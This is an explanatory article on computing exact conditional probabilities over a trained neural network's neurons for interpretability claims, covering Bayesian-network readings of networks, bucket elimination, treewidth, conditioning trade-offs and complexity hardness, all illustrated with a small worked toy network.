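# Exact probability checks on trained neural networks and the cost of variable elimination

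## What is an exact probability check on a trained network?

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called its bias, and passes the result through a simple activation function. The neurons are arranged in layers. Each layer feeds the next, and the last produces the output, such as a label for an image. Training adjusts the weights and biases, which then stay fixed, so the same input always gives the same output and the same value at every neuron.

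Researchers who study what a trained network has learned often make claims like "when this neuron is active, the picture usually shows a dog". The word "usually" makes this a claim about probability. An exact probability check, or exact check for short, computes the true value of P(B given A), the probability that event B holds among the cases where event A holds. A and B can concern the network's inputs, its outputs or its internal variables, which are quantities it computes along the way, such as one neuron's activation or a feature read from several neurons together.

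### Where the probabilities come from

For any one input, the state of a trained network is a fixed list of numbers, so any randomness has to come from the inputs. If we draw an input at random from a chosen probability distribution, called the input distribution, and run the network, the value of every neuron is random too. The result is a joint distribution, which gives a probability for every combination of values of the inputs, the internal variables and the output. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026), a paper on the statistics of claims about network internals, sets out a small network in this way. The input X follows a stated distribution, the first hidden layer is a function of X, the second is a function of the first, and the output is a function of the second.

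The running example is a toy network small enough to check by hand. It has four inputs, x1 to x4, each independently on with probability 1/2. Neuron h1 is on if at least two of x1, x2 and x3 are on. Neuron h2 is on if at least two of x2, x3 and x4 are on, and h3 is on if at least one of x1 and x4 is on. The output y is on exactly when h1, h2 and h3 are all on. The inputs have 16 possible combinations, each with probability 1/16.

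| x1 x2 x3 x4 | h1 | h2 | h3 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 0 0 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 0 1 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 0 1 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 1 0 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 1 0 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 1 1 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 1 1 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 0 0 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 0 1 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 0 1 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 1 0 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
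| 1 1 0 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 1 1 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 1 1 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The conditional probability of B given A is P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A), which is defined only if P(A) is above zero. We can do two exact checks using the table. In 8 of the 16 rows, h1 is on, and h2 is also on in 6 of those, so P(h2 on given h1 on) = (6/16) / (8/16) = 6/8. The output is on in 5 of the same 8 rows, so P(y on given h1 on) = 5/8.

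These probabilities hold only for this input distribution. Suppose x4 is always on while the other three inputs stay fair. Then only four of the rows with h1 on can occur, and h2 and y are on in all of them, so both probabilities rise to 1. If x4 is always off, they fall to 1/2 and 1/4. Because the probabilities can change while the weights stay the same, Asiaee wants evaluators to declare the input distribution as part of any claim about a network's internals.

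### Interpretability claims as conditional probabilities

Much of the work on single neurons already uses quantities of this kind, though not always under that name. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) collected scoring methods from 19 studies that attach short verbal descriptions to neurons. In perhaps the most common method, people look at the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and judge whether the description fits them. This in effect estimates P(concept present given neuron active).

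Their toy case shows why that number can mislead. It has six images (a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a neuron that is active on the first three. The description "animal" gets a perfect score because every image that activates the neuron shows an animal, but P(neuron active given animal) is only 1/2. For "dog", the reverse probability is 1, but only two of the three images that activate the neuron show a dog. Of the three descriptions, only "pet" scores 1 in both directions. A claim that a neuron detects something therefore needs at least two conditional probabilities. The running example has the same asymmetry, since P(y on given h1 on) is 5/8 and P(h1 on given y on) is 1.

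*Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis* (Formica, Zanenga and colleagues, 2026) instead writes the claim as an explicit rule, such as "if this neuron is at most 4.32 and that one at most 1.94, the image shows a 1". The rules come from decision trees fitted to recorded activations. A rule's precision is P(conclusion given condition), the share of inputs meeting the condition for which the conclusion is right. Its recall is P(condition given conclusion). The paper computes both by counting inputs in a dataset. On MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 labelled images of handwritten digits, single rules had an average precision of 99.63% and an average recall of 60.3%. Joining several rules for the same digit with "or" raised recall on test images by about 26% and lowered precision by less than 1%.

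"The image shows a 1" is an event about the input, not something the network computes. An exact check could include it only if someone could say, for every possible input, whether it shows a 1. People have labeled only a finite set of images, so exact checks are best suited to claims in which both events concern quantities the network computes or some explicit property of the input.

Conditional probabilities also describe a network running without intervention. Many interpretability experiments instead intervene, for example by forcing a neuron to a chosen value and watching the output, and this can give different results. Forcing h1 on in the running example does not change h2, which depends only on the inputs. h2 is therefore on for 8 of the 16 inputs, compared with 6/8 when h1 is observed to be on. The output is on for 7 of the 16 inputs, compared with 5/8 under observation. From here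 on, P(B given A) always refers to observation.

### Factors, parents and the moral graph

Listing every input works for 16 rows. A method that avoids listing them all has to use the structure of the joint distribution, and the usual way to write down that structure is a Bayesian network, also called a belief network. *Bucket elimination* (Dechter, 2013) defines it as a directed graph without cycles whose nodes are random variables. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows pointing to it, and each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. Multiplying the tables together gives the joint distribution.

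The graph of the running example is the wiring diagram of the toy network. The inputs have no parents, h1 has the parents x1, x2 and x3, and so on up to y, whose parents are the three hidden neurons. Hence

P(all variables) = P(x1) P(x2) P(x3) P(x4) × P(h1 given x1, x2, x3) × P(h2 given x2, x3, x4) × P(h3 given x1, x4) × P(y given h1, h2, h3).

Each term on the right is a factor, a table that assigns a number to every combination of values of its variables. The factor for x1 has two entries, both 1/2. The factor for h3 covers three variables and has eight entries, each of which is 1 if the value of h3 agrees with the rule "x1 or x4" and 0 otherwise. The probability that the inputs are 1, 1, 1, 0 and every neuron is on is the product of four halves and four ones, which is 1/16. If y is off instead, the last factor is 0, so the probability is 0. Of the 256 combinations of the eight variables,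 16 have a probability above zero, one for each row of the table.

The moral graph has a line between any two variables that share a factor. We draw it by joining all the parents of each variable to one another and dropping the arrowheads. For example, no arrow runs between x1 and x4, but both are parents of h3, so the moral graph has a line between them. In the running example, this links all six pairs of inputs and joins the three hidden neurons to one another.

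### Two ways to read a network as a Bayesian network

The factors above, except those of the inputs, contain only zeros and ones. In this deterministic reading, each neuron is a functional dependency, a variable whose value is determined by its parents' values. *Neural Network Attributions* (2019) contains a short proof that any feedforward network has this form, with a separate source of noise behind each input and every later neuron a function of the layer before it. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) relies on the same mapping. Both describe it using structural causal models, where each variable has an equation that computes its value from its parents' values.

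The deterministic reading requires very few assumptions beyond the input distribution. The toy network and the 2019 proof use independent inputs for convenience. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are not independent, so a realistic input distribution needs extra arrows among the inputs, or extra variables above them, for the product of factors to be correct.

Another, older approach makes the neurons themselves random. Saul, Jaakkola and Jordan, in *Mean Field Theory for Sigmoid Belief Networks*, trace the sigmoid belief network to work by Neal in 1992. Each variable in such a network is either on or off. It is on with probability σ(z), where z is the weighted sum of its parents' values plus a bias, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. The hidden units therefore vary from run to run even when the input is fixed, which suits a model of uncertain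 hidden causes.

An ordinary network with sigmoid activations has the same graph and the same formula at each node as a sigmoid belief network, but its forward pass (one run from input to output) can give different probabilities. Li, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *On Neural Networks as Infinite Tree-Structured Probabilistic Graphical Models*, explain that this is because the forward pass treats the expected value of each hidden unit as though it were the unit's actual value. For example, if a hidden unit is on with probability 1/2 and feeds an output with weight 4 and no bias, the output in the sigmoid belief network is on with probability ½σ(4) + ½σ(0), about 0.74. The forward pass computes σ(4 × ½) = σ(2), about 0.88.

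Li and colleagues then define a different probabilistic model that does agree with the forward pass, though they do not suggest building it. They split every shared parent into separate copies, each with its own copy of everything upstream, until the graph is a tree. They then replace each non-output unit with L copies and divide the outgoing weights by L. As L grows without limit, the average over the copies approaches its expected value, and the probability that any given unit is on, for a given input, converges to the number the forward pass computes. They also prove that the gradients used in training match.

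The choice of reading matters when checking a trained network. The stochastic reading assumes on/off units set by biased coin flips, but a network in use has no such randomness, so probabilities from the sigmoid belief network describe a different model with the same weights. The infinite tree corrects each unit's individual probability, but its copies of one neuron can take different values in the same draw. In the real network, h1 has a single value that everything downstream receives, and a question such as "how often is h2 on when h1 is on?" is about that shared value. The deterministic reading preserves it, so all the exact checks below use that reading unless the text says otherwise.

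### Bayesian interpolants

McMillan (2020), in *Bayesian Interpolants as Explanations for Neural Inferences*, used checks of this type to explain a network's inferences. He adapted the Craig interpolant from automated reasoning. If a premise A implies a conclusion B, a Craig interpolant is a statement I that follows from A, implies B, and mentions only variables that A and B share. McMillan replaced implication with high probability. Given a set of variables V, typically the activations of one hidden layer, and a level α such as 0.98, a Bayesian interpolant is a statement I about V for which P(I given A) and P(B given I) are both at least α.

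In the running example, let A be the input 1, 1, 1, 0, let B be "y is on", and let V be the hidden layer. The statement "h1 is on" is true for this input but gives P(B given I) = 5/8. The statement "h1 and h2 are on" gives 5/6, which qualifies at α = 0.8. Adding h3 brings the probability to 1.

When A is a single input, as in McMillan's experiments, P(I given A) can only be 0 or 1 because the network is deterministic, so the only informative probability is P(B given I). When A is broader, multiplying the bounds for the two steps shows that P(B given A) is at least α² only if A and B are independent given I, which is not guaranteed, according to the documentation of Nnitp, a tool that computes these interpolants.

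McMillan tried the method on a network that classifies MNIST digits with 98.2% accuracy. He had no formula for the distribution of handwritten digits, so he treated the images as a random sample from it and used frequencies in place of probabilities. His procedure used the first 20,000 training images to find a bound on one unit's activation ("at least c" or "at most c") that predicted the network's answer well. It then kept only the images that satisfied the bound and added further bounds until the precision on the remaining images reached the target. For images that the network classified as 7, the interpolants used an average of 3.2 bounds, with 4,732 units available. Their average precision was 0.982, meaning that the network answered 7 for about 98% of the images that satisfied the bounds. Their average recall was 0.123, meaning that the bounds held for about one in eight of the images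 classified as 7.

McMillan also explained the hidden-layer conditions in terms of pixels, using a second interpolant at the input. These pixel-level interpolants used about 12 of the 784 pixels. Multiplying the steps as if they were independent predicted a precision near 0.92, and the measured value was 0.996. However, 51% of 1,000 pixel-level interpolants were true of none of the 40,000 held-out images, so the measured value leaves out about half of the explanations, for which P(B given I) could not be estimated. Their conditions may well hold for some digit that a person could write. Counting over a dataset cannot estimate the probability when no image meets the conditions, but an exact check under an explicit input distribution could compute it, if it were computationally feasible. McMillan also says that an interpolant is a statistical explanation and not a causal one, because the units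 it names may merely be correlated with the output.

Researchers are still working on the purely logical version, where the probability must be 1. In *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026) compute conditions on the input that guarantee the classification for every input satisfying them. They use solvers for logical formulas with arithmetic, and techniques including Craig interpolation. Such a guarantee needs no input distribution, but a condition that works for 98% of inputs fails the test, as does one that works for only half.

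### What "exact" rules out

An estimate from samples is not exact. In a sample of 100 random inputs to the toy network, h1 will be on for about 50, and the fraction of those with y also on will typically differ from the exact probability, 5/8, by around 0.07. More samples reduce the error but don't eliminate it.

Upper and lower bounds give an exact probability only when they meet. For sigmoid belief networks, where summing over all hidden configurations is infeasible if the network is large and dense, Saul and colleagues compute a guaranteed lower bound on the logarithm of the probability. *Computing Upper and Lower Bounds on Likelihoods in Intractable Networks* (2013) adds upper bounds, but only for networks with two levels. Gaps between bounds are a bigger problem for a conditional probability because it is a ratio. If we know only that P(h1 on and y on) lies between 4/16 and 6/16 and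 P(h1 on) between 7/16 and 9/16, then P(y on given h1 on) could be anywhere from 0.44 to 0.86. Lower bounds alone on the numerator and denominator put almost no limit on the ratio.

Exactness is always relative to the input distribution. If the distribution is defined as 20,000 particular images, each equally likely, then McMillan's counts over those images are exact, and the check takes one run of the network per image. Exact checks become difficult when the distribution covers more inputs than anyone can list. In a smaller idealisation, Kolárik and colleagues model the network in true real-number arithmetic, because the rounded arithmetic of actual computers is much harder to reason about soundly. A result that is exact for this idealised network can in principle differ from the behaviour of the network running on a computer.

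Each extra on/off input doubles the number of rows in the table. For an image the size of an MNIST digit, with pixels that are only black or white, the table would have 2^784 rows, or about 10^236.

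## How does variable elimination compute a conditional probability, and what sets its cost?

Variable elimination computes the same sums as the truth table of the running example, but without listing the rows. It uses the distributive law, a×b + a×c = a×(b + c). *Exact or approximate inference in graphical models* (Peyrard, Cros and colleagues, 2015) counts two multiplications and one addition on the left, and one of each on the right. The saving is tiny here, but it compounds in a product of many factors. A given variable usually appears in only a few of them, so the sum over that variable needs to include only those few. Repeating this for every variable turns one huge sum into a series of small ones, provided the tables produced along the way stay small.

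Peyrard and colleagues trace variable elimination to work by Bertelé and Brioschi in 1972. They also list other appearances of the idea, including the Davis–Putnam procedure for logical formulas (1960) and the Viterbi algorithm for hidden Markov chains. The version below is bucket elimination, which Dechter first presented in 1996 and which is mostly a system of bookkeeping.

### The algorithm

1. Choose an order for the variables. The algorithm works through it from last to first, and "highest" below means latest in this order.
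2. Make one bucket per variable. Put each factor in the bucket of the highest variable it mentions.
3. Put each observation, such as h1 = 1, in the bucket of the variable it concerns.
4. Process the buckets from highest to lowest. In a bucket without an observation, multiply all the factors together, sum the product over the bucket's variable, and put the resulting new factor in the bucket of its own highest variable. In a bucket with an observation, substitute the observed value into each factor and pass the shortened factors down one by one, without multiplying them.
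5. The last bucket leaves a single number, the probability of everything observed.

The special rule for observations in step 4 saves space. Suppose the bucket of B contains the observation B = 1, one factor over A and B, and another over B and C. Substituting B = 1 into each factor leaves one table over A and another over C, whereas multiplying the factors first would create a single table over A and C together. Dechter therefore advises putting observed variables at the end of the order, so that the algorithm reaches them first.

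The conditional probability P(B | A) is the ratio of two such numbers. One run with the observations for both A and B gives P(A and B), and a second run with only those for A gives P(A). Dechter's procedure needs only one run. It puts the variable that B concerns first in the order and never sums it out, so the last bucket processed holds a table with one entry for each of that variable's values. The entries add up to P(A), and dividing each entry by that total gives the conditional probabilities.

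Both events here fix the values of single variables. An event involving several variables, such as "h1 or h3 is on", is added as another factor, a table over h1 and h3 with a 1 wherever the event holds and a 0 elsewhere. That factor adds a line between h1 and h3 in the moral graph if they aren't already joined, and extra lines can increase the computation needed.

### The running example, bucket by bucket

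P(h2 on given h1 on) is 6/8 in the truth table, and variable elimination can compute it without using all eight of the network's factors. The output y appears in only one factor, P(y given h1, h2, h3), and for any values of the three neurons the probabilities of y = 0 and y = 1 add up to 1. Summing out y therefore replaces that factor with the number 1. This leaves h3 only in its own factor, so it can be summed out in the same way. Dechter's lecture slides, *Exact Inference Algorithms*, include this step as the pruning of irrelevant subnetworks. In a layered network, a check on two neurons in the same layer can therefore ignore every later layer and the other neurons in that layer.

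Six variables remain. With the order x2, x3, x1, x4, h1, h2, the run for P(h1 on and h2 on) goes as follows.

| Bucket | What it holds | What it passes down |
|---|---|---|
| h2 | P(h2 given x2, x3, x4), h2 = 1 | a 0/1 table over x2, x3, x4, to bucket x4 |
| h1 | P(h1 given x1, x2, x3), h1 = 1 | a 0/1 table over x1, x2, x3, to bucket x1 |
| x4 | P(x4), the table from h2 | a table over x2, x3, to bucket x3 |
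| x1 | P(x1), the table from h1 | a table over x2, x3, to bucket x3 |
| x3 | P(x3), the tables from x4 and x1 | a table over x2 with entries 1/8 and 5/8 |
| x2 | P(x2), the table from x3 | the number 3/8 |

Processing the bucket of x1 leaves a table over (x2, x3) that gives the probability that h1 is on for each setting of x2 and x3. If both are off, h1 is off whatever x1 is, so the entry is 0. If exactly one is on, h1 is on only when x1 is, so the entry is 1/2. If both are on, h1 is always on, so the entry is 1. By symmetry, the bucket of x4 leaves a table with the same four entries for h2. Multiplying the two tables entry by entry gives 0, 1/4, 1/4 and 1. Each setting of x2 and x3 has probability 1/4, so the total is (0 + 1/4 + 1/4 + 1)/4 = 3/8.

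The run for P(h1 on) has no observation on h2, so h2 and then x4 drop out, as y and h3 did. The result is (0 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 1)/4 = 1/2, so P(h2 on | h1 on) is 3/8 divided by 1/2, or 3/4. Dechter's single run would have ended with a table containing 1/8 for h2 off and 3/8 for h2 on, which add up to 1/2 and give the same answer.

This calculation never built a table of more than three variables, because h1 and h2 share only x2 and x3. Once those two are fixed, h1 depends only on x1 and h2 only on x4, so the algorithm can handle h1 and h2 separately.

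### Induced width and treewidth

The sizes of the tables depend only on which variables share factors, so we can work them out from the moral graph before doing any arithmetic on probabilities. We take the variables in elimination order. For each one, we draw a line between every unconnected pair of its current neighbours, then delete the variable. The new lines, which Peyrard and colleagues call fill-in edges, are needed because summing out a variable leaves a single factor over all its neighbours.

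The induced width of an elimination order, w, is the largest number of neighbours any variable has when the algorithm deletes it. This equals the number of variables in the largest factor the algorithm records after summing a variable out. The treewidth of a graph is the smallest induced width of any order. The algorithm removes observed variables from the graph before elimination starts, and this adds no lines because substituting a value does not combine factors.

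A tree has treewidth 1 because it always has a leaf, a variable with one neighbour, and deleting leaves one after another never adds a line. A grid with r rows and c columns has treewidth equal to the smaller of r and c. If every pair among m variables shares a factor, the treewidth is m − 1, because whichever variable is deleted first has the other m − 1 as neighbours.

### From induced width to time and memory

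Suppose a variable has w neighbours when it is eliminated and every variable can take d values. The product of the factors in its bucket covers w + 1 variables, so the algorithm has to compute d^(w+1) entries. Summing out the variable leaves d^w entries to store. The algorithm doesn't need to store the full product, because it can add up the d terms for one stored entry before starting on the next. For n variables, this takes about n × d^(w+1) operations, and the largest stored table has d^w entries. Dechter's slides give the same bounds, with up to n tables of that size in storage.

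The cost grows linearly with the number of variables but exponentially with the induced width. A chain of a million on/off variables has treewidth 1, so a laptop can eliminate it using tables with two entries each. The figures below assume on/off variables (d = 2), 8 bytes per entry and a processor that computes a billion product entries per second.

| Induced width w | Memory for the largest stored table | Time to compute that table |
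|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 MB | 2 milliseconds |
| 30 | 8 GB | 2 seconds |
| 40 | 8 TB | 37 minutes |
| 50 | 8,192 TB | 26 days |

Variable elimination usually runs out of memory before it runs out of time. At w = 40 the running time is still tolerable, but the table is far larger than the working memory of an ordinary computer. When Peyrard and colleagues ran elimination on 1,344 benchmark problems from genetics, computer vision and constraint solving, with 4 GB of memory and one hour for each, it ran out of memory on 83% of them. They were looking for the most probable state, which replaces the sums with maxima but requires tables of the same size.

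The tables in the worked example were small because of the particular question. With all eight variables included and nothing observed, the network's moral graph has treewidth 5. Without y, six of the remaining seven variables have five neighbours each, so eliminating any of those six first gives an induced width of at least 5. The seventh, h3, is connected only to x1, x4, h1 and h2. Eliminating it first connects x4 to h1 and x1 to h2, which leaves the other six variables all connected to each other, so the next one eliminated has five neighbours. Adding y back cannot lower the treewidth, and eliminating y, then h3, then the rest in any order achieves 5.

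With an induced width of 5, the largest product table covers six variables and has 64 entries, while the truth table has only 16 rows. Elimination therefore does more work than listing the inputs for a question about this whole network. P(y on given h1 on) needs every variable, but the observations remove y and h1 from the graph, which lowers the treewidth to 4 and the size of the largest product table to 32 entries, still twice the number of rows. Many of these entries are zero because a neuron's value follows from its inputs, but plain elimination computes them anyway. Elimination beats enumeration only when the induced width is clearly below the number of inputs.

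### Why the order matters

Suppose one variable, the hub, shares a two-variable factor with each of k leaves, and the leaves share no factors with each other. Eliminating the hub first requires multiplying all k factors together and then summing out the hub, which leaves one factor over k variables. Eliminating the leaves first gives k factors over the hub alone. Both orders give the same answer, but with on/off variables and k = 30, the first stores a table of 8 GB and the second stores thirty tables of two entries each.

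Reordering does not help for a neuron with k inputs, even though its wiring diagram is the same star. The neuron's factor covers the neuron and all k inputs, so the moral graph connects every pair of them, and every elimination order has an induced width of at least k.

Less extreme cases are common. One of Dechter's six-variable networks has an induced width of 2 in one order and 3 in the reverse. Peyrard and colleagues describe several hidden chains that influence each other from one time step to the next, such as the presence of a pest in neighbouring fields. Eliminating the variables one time step at a time gives factors with at most one more variable than there are chains, while eliminating them one chain at a time gives factors with one more variable than there are time steps. For three fields over 100 steps, that is 4 variables against 101. A table over 4 variables has 16 entries here,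 but no computer could store one over 101.

### Finding a good order

Computing the treewidth of an arbitrary graph is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. Korhonen (2021), in *A Single-Exponential Time 2-Approximation Algorithm for Treewidth*, credits the result to Arnborg, Corneil and Proskurowski in 1987. They started from another hard problem, cutwidth, the problem of arranging a graph's vertices in a line so that as few edges as possible cross any one gap. According to *An Improved Parameterized Algorithm for Treewidth* (2022), the 1987 construction turns a cutwidth problem on n vertices into a treewidth problem on roughly n² vertices, so a fast method for treewidth would also solve cutwidth quickly.

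Bonnet (2024) shows in *Treewidth Inapproximability and Tight ETH Lower Bound* that even approximating treewidth within a factor of 1.00005 is NP-hard. The paper also shows that computing treewidth exactly takes time exponential in the number of vertices in the worst case, if the exponential-time hypothesis is true. This hypothesis is a widely used assumption about how hard it is to satisfy logical formulas.

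These results concern graphs in general. The problem is easier on graphs of small treewidth because it is fixed-parameter tractable, which means an algorithm can solve it in time f(k) times a polynomial in the size of the graph, where k is the treewidth. Bodlaender's exact algorithm from the 1990s runs in time 2^O(k³) × n, where O(k³) grows no faster than a constant times k³. *Courcelle's Theorem in Truly Linear FPT* (Korhonen, Lokshtanov and Saurabh, 2026) improves this to a time proportional to the size of the graph plus, rather than times, a function of k. But the function of k can be enormous, so much of the research has gone into approximation.

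Korhonen's 2021 algorithm is the main recent advance in approximating treewidth. It works with a tree decomposition, which arranges overlapping groups of variables, called bags, in a tree. Every two variables joined by a line share at least one bag, and the bags containing any given variable form a connected part of the tree. An elimination order yields a tree decomposition with one bag for each variable and the neighbours it has when it is eliminated. A decomposition can also be converted into an elimination order, and the induced width corresponds to the size of the largest bag minus one. Given a target k, the algorithm starts from a rough decomposition and tries to split the largest bag. If that bag has at least 2k + 3 variables and the treewidth is at most k, then some set of at most k + 1 variables separates the graph into three parts, each with at most half of the bag. Splitting the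 bag along that set gives smaller bags. The algorithm repeats this until the largest bag has at most 2k + 2 variables, or until it finds no split, which proves that the treewidth is above k. It runs in 2^O(k) × n time.

This guarantee is weak for exact checks because the factor of two applies to the exponent of the table size. If the treewidth is 20, the best order needs an 8 MB table, but the algorithm may return an order with an induced width of 41, which needs a 16 TB table. The running time also has large constants. *Optimized 2-Approximation of Treewidth* (2024) gives the running time of Korhonen's algorithm as about 1782^k × n and reduces it to 81^k × n, leaving out polynomial factors in k. At k = 10, 81^k is about 10^19. These are worst-case bounds, but they explain why people who run elimination mostly use simple greedy rules instead.

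The most popular rule, min-fill, eliminates at each step the variable whose deletion adds the fewest new lines. In the running example, it starts with y, which adds none, and gives an induced width of 5, the lowest possible. Peyrard and colleagues compared min-fill with two other simple rules on their benchmarks and found that it gave the lowest induced widths. None of the three took more than 0.37 seconds on any problem. Repeating min-fill up to 30,000 times with random tie-breaking improved the results only slightly. *A Complete Anytime Algorithm for Treewidth* (2012) also finds min-fill better than its usual alternatives but warns that such rules have no guarantee and can produce widths very far from the true treewidth.

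A bad result from min-fill could mean a hard graph or just an unlucky order, and lower bounds on the treewidth help to tell these apart. Deleting variables or lines, or merging two neighbouring variables into one, never raises the treewidth. The first variable eliminated has at least as many neighbours as the least connected variable in the graph. So if some sequence of deletions and mergers produces a graph in which every variable has at least 30 neighbours, the treewidth of the original is at least 30, and no elimination order can have a width below 30. Krone (2026), in *SAT-Driven Exact Treewidth via Safe Separators and Structure-Aware Encodings*, first computes a lower bound of this type and a greedy upper bound, and stops if they agree. The bounds can differ, as in the running example, where the treewidth is 5 but no sequence of deletions and mergers proves a lower bound above 4.

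When the bounds differ, Krone's program tries to split the graph into pieces that it can solve separately without changing the treewidth. For pieces that it cannot split further, it writes a logical formula that can be satisfied only if there is an order with induced width at most w, and runs a general-purpose solver on it for one value of w after another. On 34 benchmark graphs, some of them from collections of Bayesian networks, the versions that split the graph first solved more cases within ten minutes than the solver alone. *Heuristic computation of exact treewidth* (2022) reports success on particularly hard graphs from a 2017 programming competition, and where its method did not find the exact treewidth, the lower bound was very close to the upper one. For graphs of moderate size, we can therefore often find out beforehand whether elimination is practical.

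### Trading memory for time

If the tables do not fit in memory, conditioning can shrink them. It fixes the values of a chosen set C of variables, as if they were observed, and runs elimination on the remaining variables. It repeats this for every combination of values of C and adds up the results. The fixed variables leave the graph, so each run has a smaller induced width, and each run can reuse the same memory. If w_C is the induced width after removing C, Dechter's bounds are about n × d^(w_C) for memory and n × d^(w_C + |C|) for time, where |C| is the number of variables in C.

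In the running example, fixing x2 and x3 separates h1 from h2. The four runs give 0 × 0, 1/2 × 1/2, 1/2 × 1/2 and 1 × 1. Weighting each by 1/4 and adding them gives 3/8 again. Now suppose that fixing ten variables lowers the induced width from 40 to 30. Elimination then runs 1,024 times with 8 GB tables instead of once with an 8 TB table, and takes about the same total time. This is the best case, in which every fixed variable lowers the induced width by one. If fixing ten variables lowers the width by only five, the total time goes up by a factor of 32.

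In the extreme case, C contains enough variables to break every cycle in the graph, which makes it a cycle-cutset. Fixing their values leaves a tree, which needs very little memory. *Topological parameters for time-space tradeoff* (Dechter and El Fattah, 2001) cites a 1972 result that the treewidth is at most one more than the size of the smallest cycle-cutset. The cutset can be far larger than the treewidth, so conditioning on it never has a better time guarantee than elimination and often has a much worse one. On a ring of variables the two guarantees are equal, because fixing one variable breaks the cycle and the treewidth is 2.

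Dechter and El Fattah also worked out intermediate trade-offs between time and memory. In their example of eight variables with d values each, plain elimination takes time of order d⁴ and memory of order d³. Merging neighbouring bags that share many variables reduces the memory to d² but raises the time to d⁵, and further merging reduces the memory to d but raises the time to d⁷. Using cutsets inside the merged bags lowers the time to d⁴ with memory d², or to d⁵ with memory d. The first of these options uses a factor of d less memory than plain elimination without increasing the exponent of the time, while the second saves another factor of d in memory but takes a factor of d more time. The savings depend on the graph.

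They then looked at eleven standard electronic test circuits. As in a trained network, every gate's output follows from its inputs. One circuit has 36 inputs and 160 gates, so its truth table would have about 69 billion rows. The circuit's moral graph is sparse, with fewer than seven lines per variable on average. They arranged the 196 variables in a tree of bags where no two neighbouring bags shared more than 23 variables. The largest table that elimination would have to pass along therefore has about 8 million entries, or 64 MB.

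Fixing all the inputs of a deterministic network is also a form of conditioning. A single forward pass then computes every other value, so this method needs negligible memory but takes one pass for each possible input. Enumerating the truth table in this way and bucket elimination are the two ends of one range of methods, and a user can choose a point between them to fit the available memory.

### Programs with repeated parts

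The cost formula implies that exact inference in Bayesian networks is fixed-parameter tractable, meaning that it takes time exponential in the treewidth and polynomial in everything else. Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg (2026), in *Fixed-Parameter Tractable Inference for Discrete Probabilistic Programs, via String Diagram Algebraisation*, extend this result to short programs made of coin flips, the logical operations "and", "or" and "not", observations, and functions that the program can call repeatedly. In one of their examples, a disease affects 1 person in 10,000, and a test for it is positive for 99% of those who have it and 2% of those who do not. The program calls the test function twice, observes one positive and one negative result, and returns a probability of disease of about 1 in 20,000.

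Function calls make such programs compact but difficult to analyse. In general, the analysis is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. The leading earlier tool, Dice, expands every call into a fresh copy of the function, so nested calls can make the program grow exponentially before Dice calculates any probabilities. Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg compute one table per function and reuse it. Their running time is exponential only in k, now the largest treewidth of any single function's graph, and polynomial in the size of the program and the number of binary digits in the answer. It also depends on the logarithm of 1/P(A), where P(A) is the probability that all the observations hold, so a condition that holds for one input in a billion does not take much longer to handle than a common one.

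The method computes the answer to a chosen number of digits because the exact value may be too long to write down. A program of n lines can have a probability as small as 2^(−2^n). Every digit is guaranteed, unlike in an estimate from samples. A neural network written as a program of this type benefits from the method if it applies the same small function in many places, as some image networks do. If one function has to take in a whole layer of neurons with many shared inputs, the running time is still exponential in that function's treewidth.

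## Can another exact algorithm avoid the exponential cost?

The exact methods described so far all take time exponential in some treewidth, or longer. Nobody can rule out a faster method, because nobody has proved that NP-hard problems lack polynomial-time algorithms. However, a fast exact algorithm for every Bayesian network would contradict assumptions that most complexity theorists accept. A fast algorithm for arbitrary probability tables is therefore unlikely, but one might still exist that exploits special properties of a particular network's tables.

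### NP-hard, #P-hard and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can verify a proposed solution in polynomial time. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some setting of a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP.

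A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting the variable settings that make a formula true. A count above zero means such a setting exists, so counting is never easier than deciding whether one exists, and it can be much harder. For example, a formula with only "and" and "or" is true when all its variables are true, so deciding is trivial. Roth (1996) proved in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning* that counting is intractable even for such formulas.

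The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is that there is a constant c > 1 such that every algorithm for 3SAT needs at least about c^n steps on the hardest formulas with n variables. 3SAT is the version of satisfiability in which the formula is a list of conditions on at most three variables each. The fastest algorithm listed in *Modern Lower Bound Techniques in Database Theory and Constraint Satisfaction* (Marx, 2021) takes about 1.308^n steps, or 460 billion for 100 variables. An algorithm that took 2^√n steps, which is 1,024 for 100 variables, would refute the ETH, but 3SAT could still lack a polynomial-time algorithm. The ETH is therefore a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, the usual assumption that no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm.

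### Hardness over all networks

Any logical formula can become a Bayesian network. Each of its n variables becomes a fair coin flip, and each "and", "or" and "not" becomes a variable whose parents determine its value. The probability that the formula is true is the number of settings that make it true divided by 2^n. In the running example, P(y on) is 5/16 because y is on for 5 of the 16 inputs. An exact inference algorithm can therefore count the settings that make a formula true, which makes exact inference #P-hard. Cooper had already proved in 1990 that it is NP-hard.

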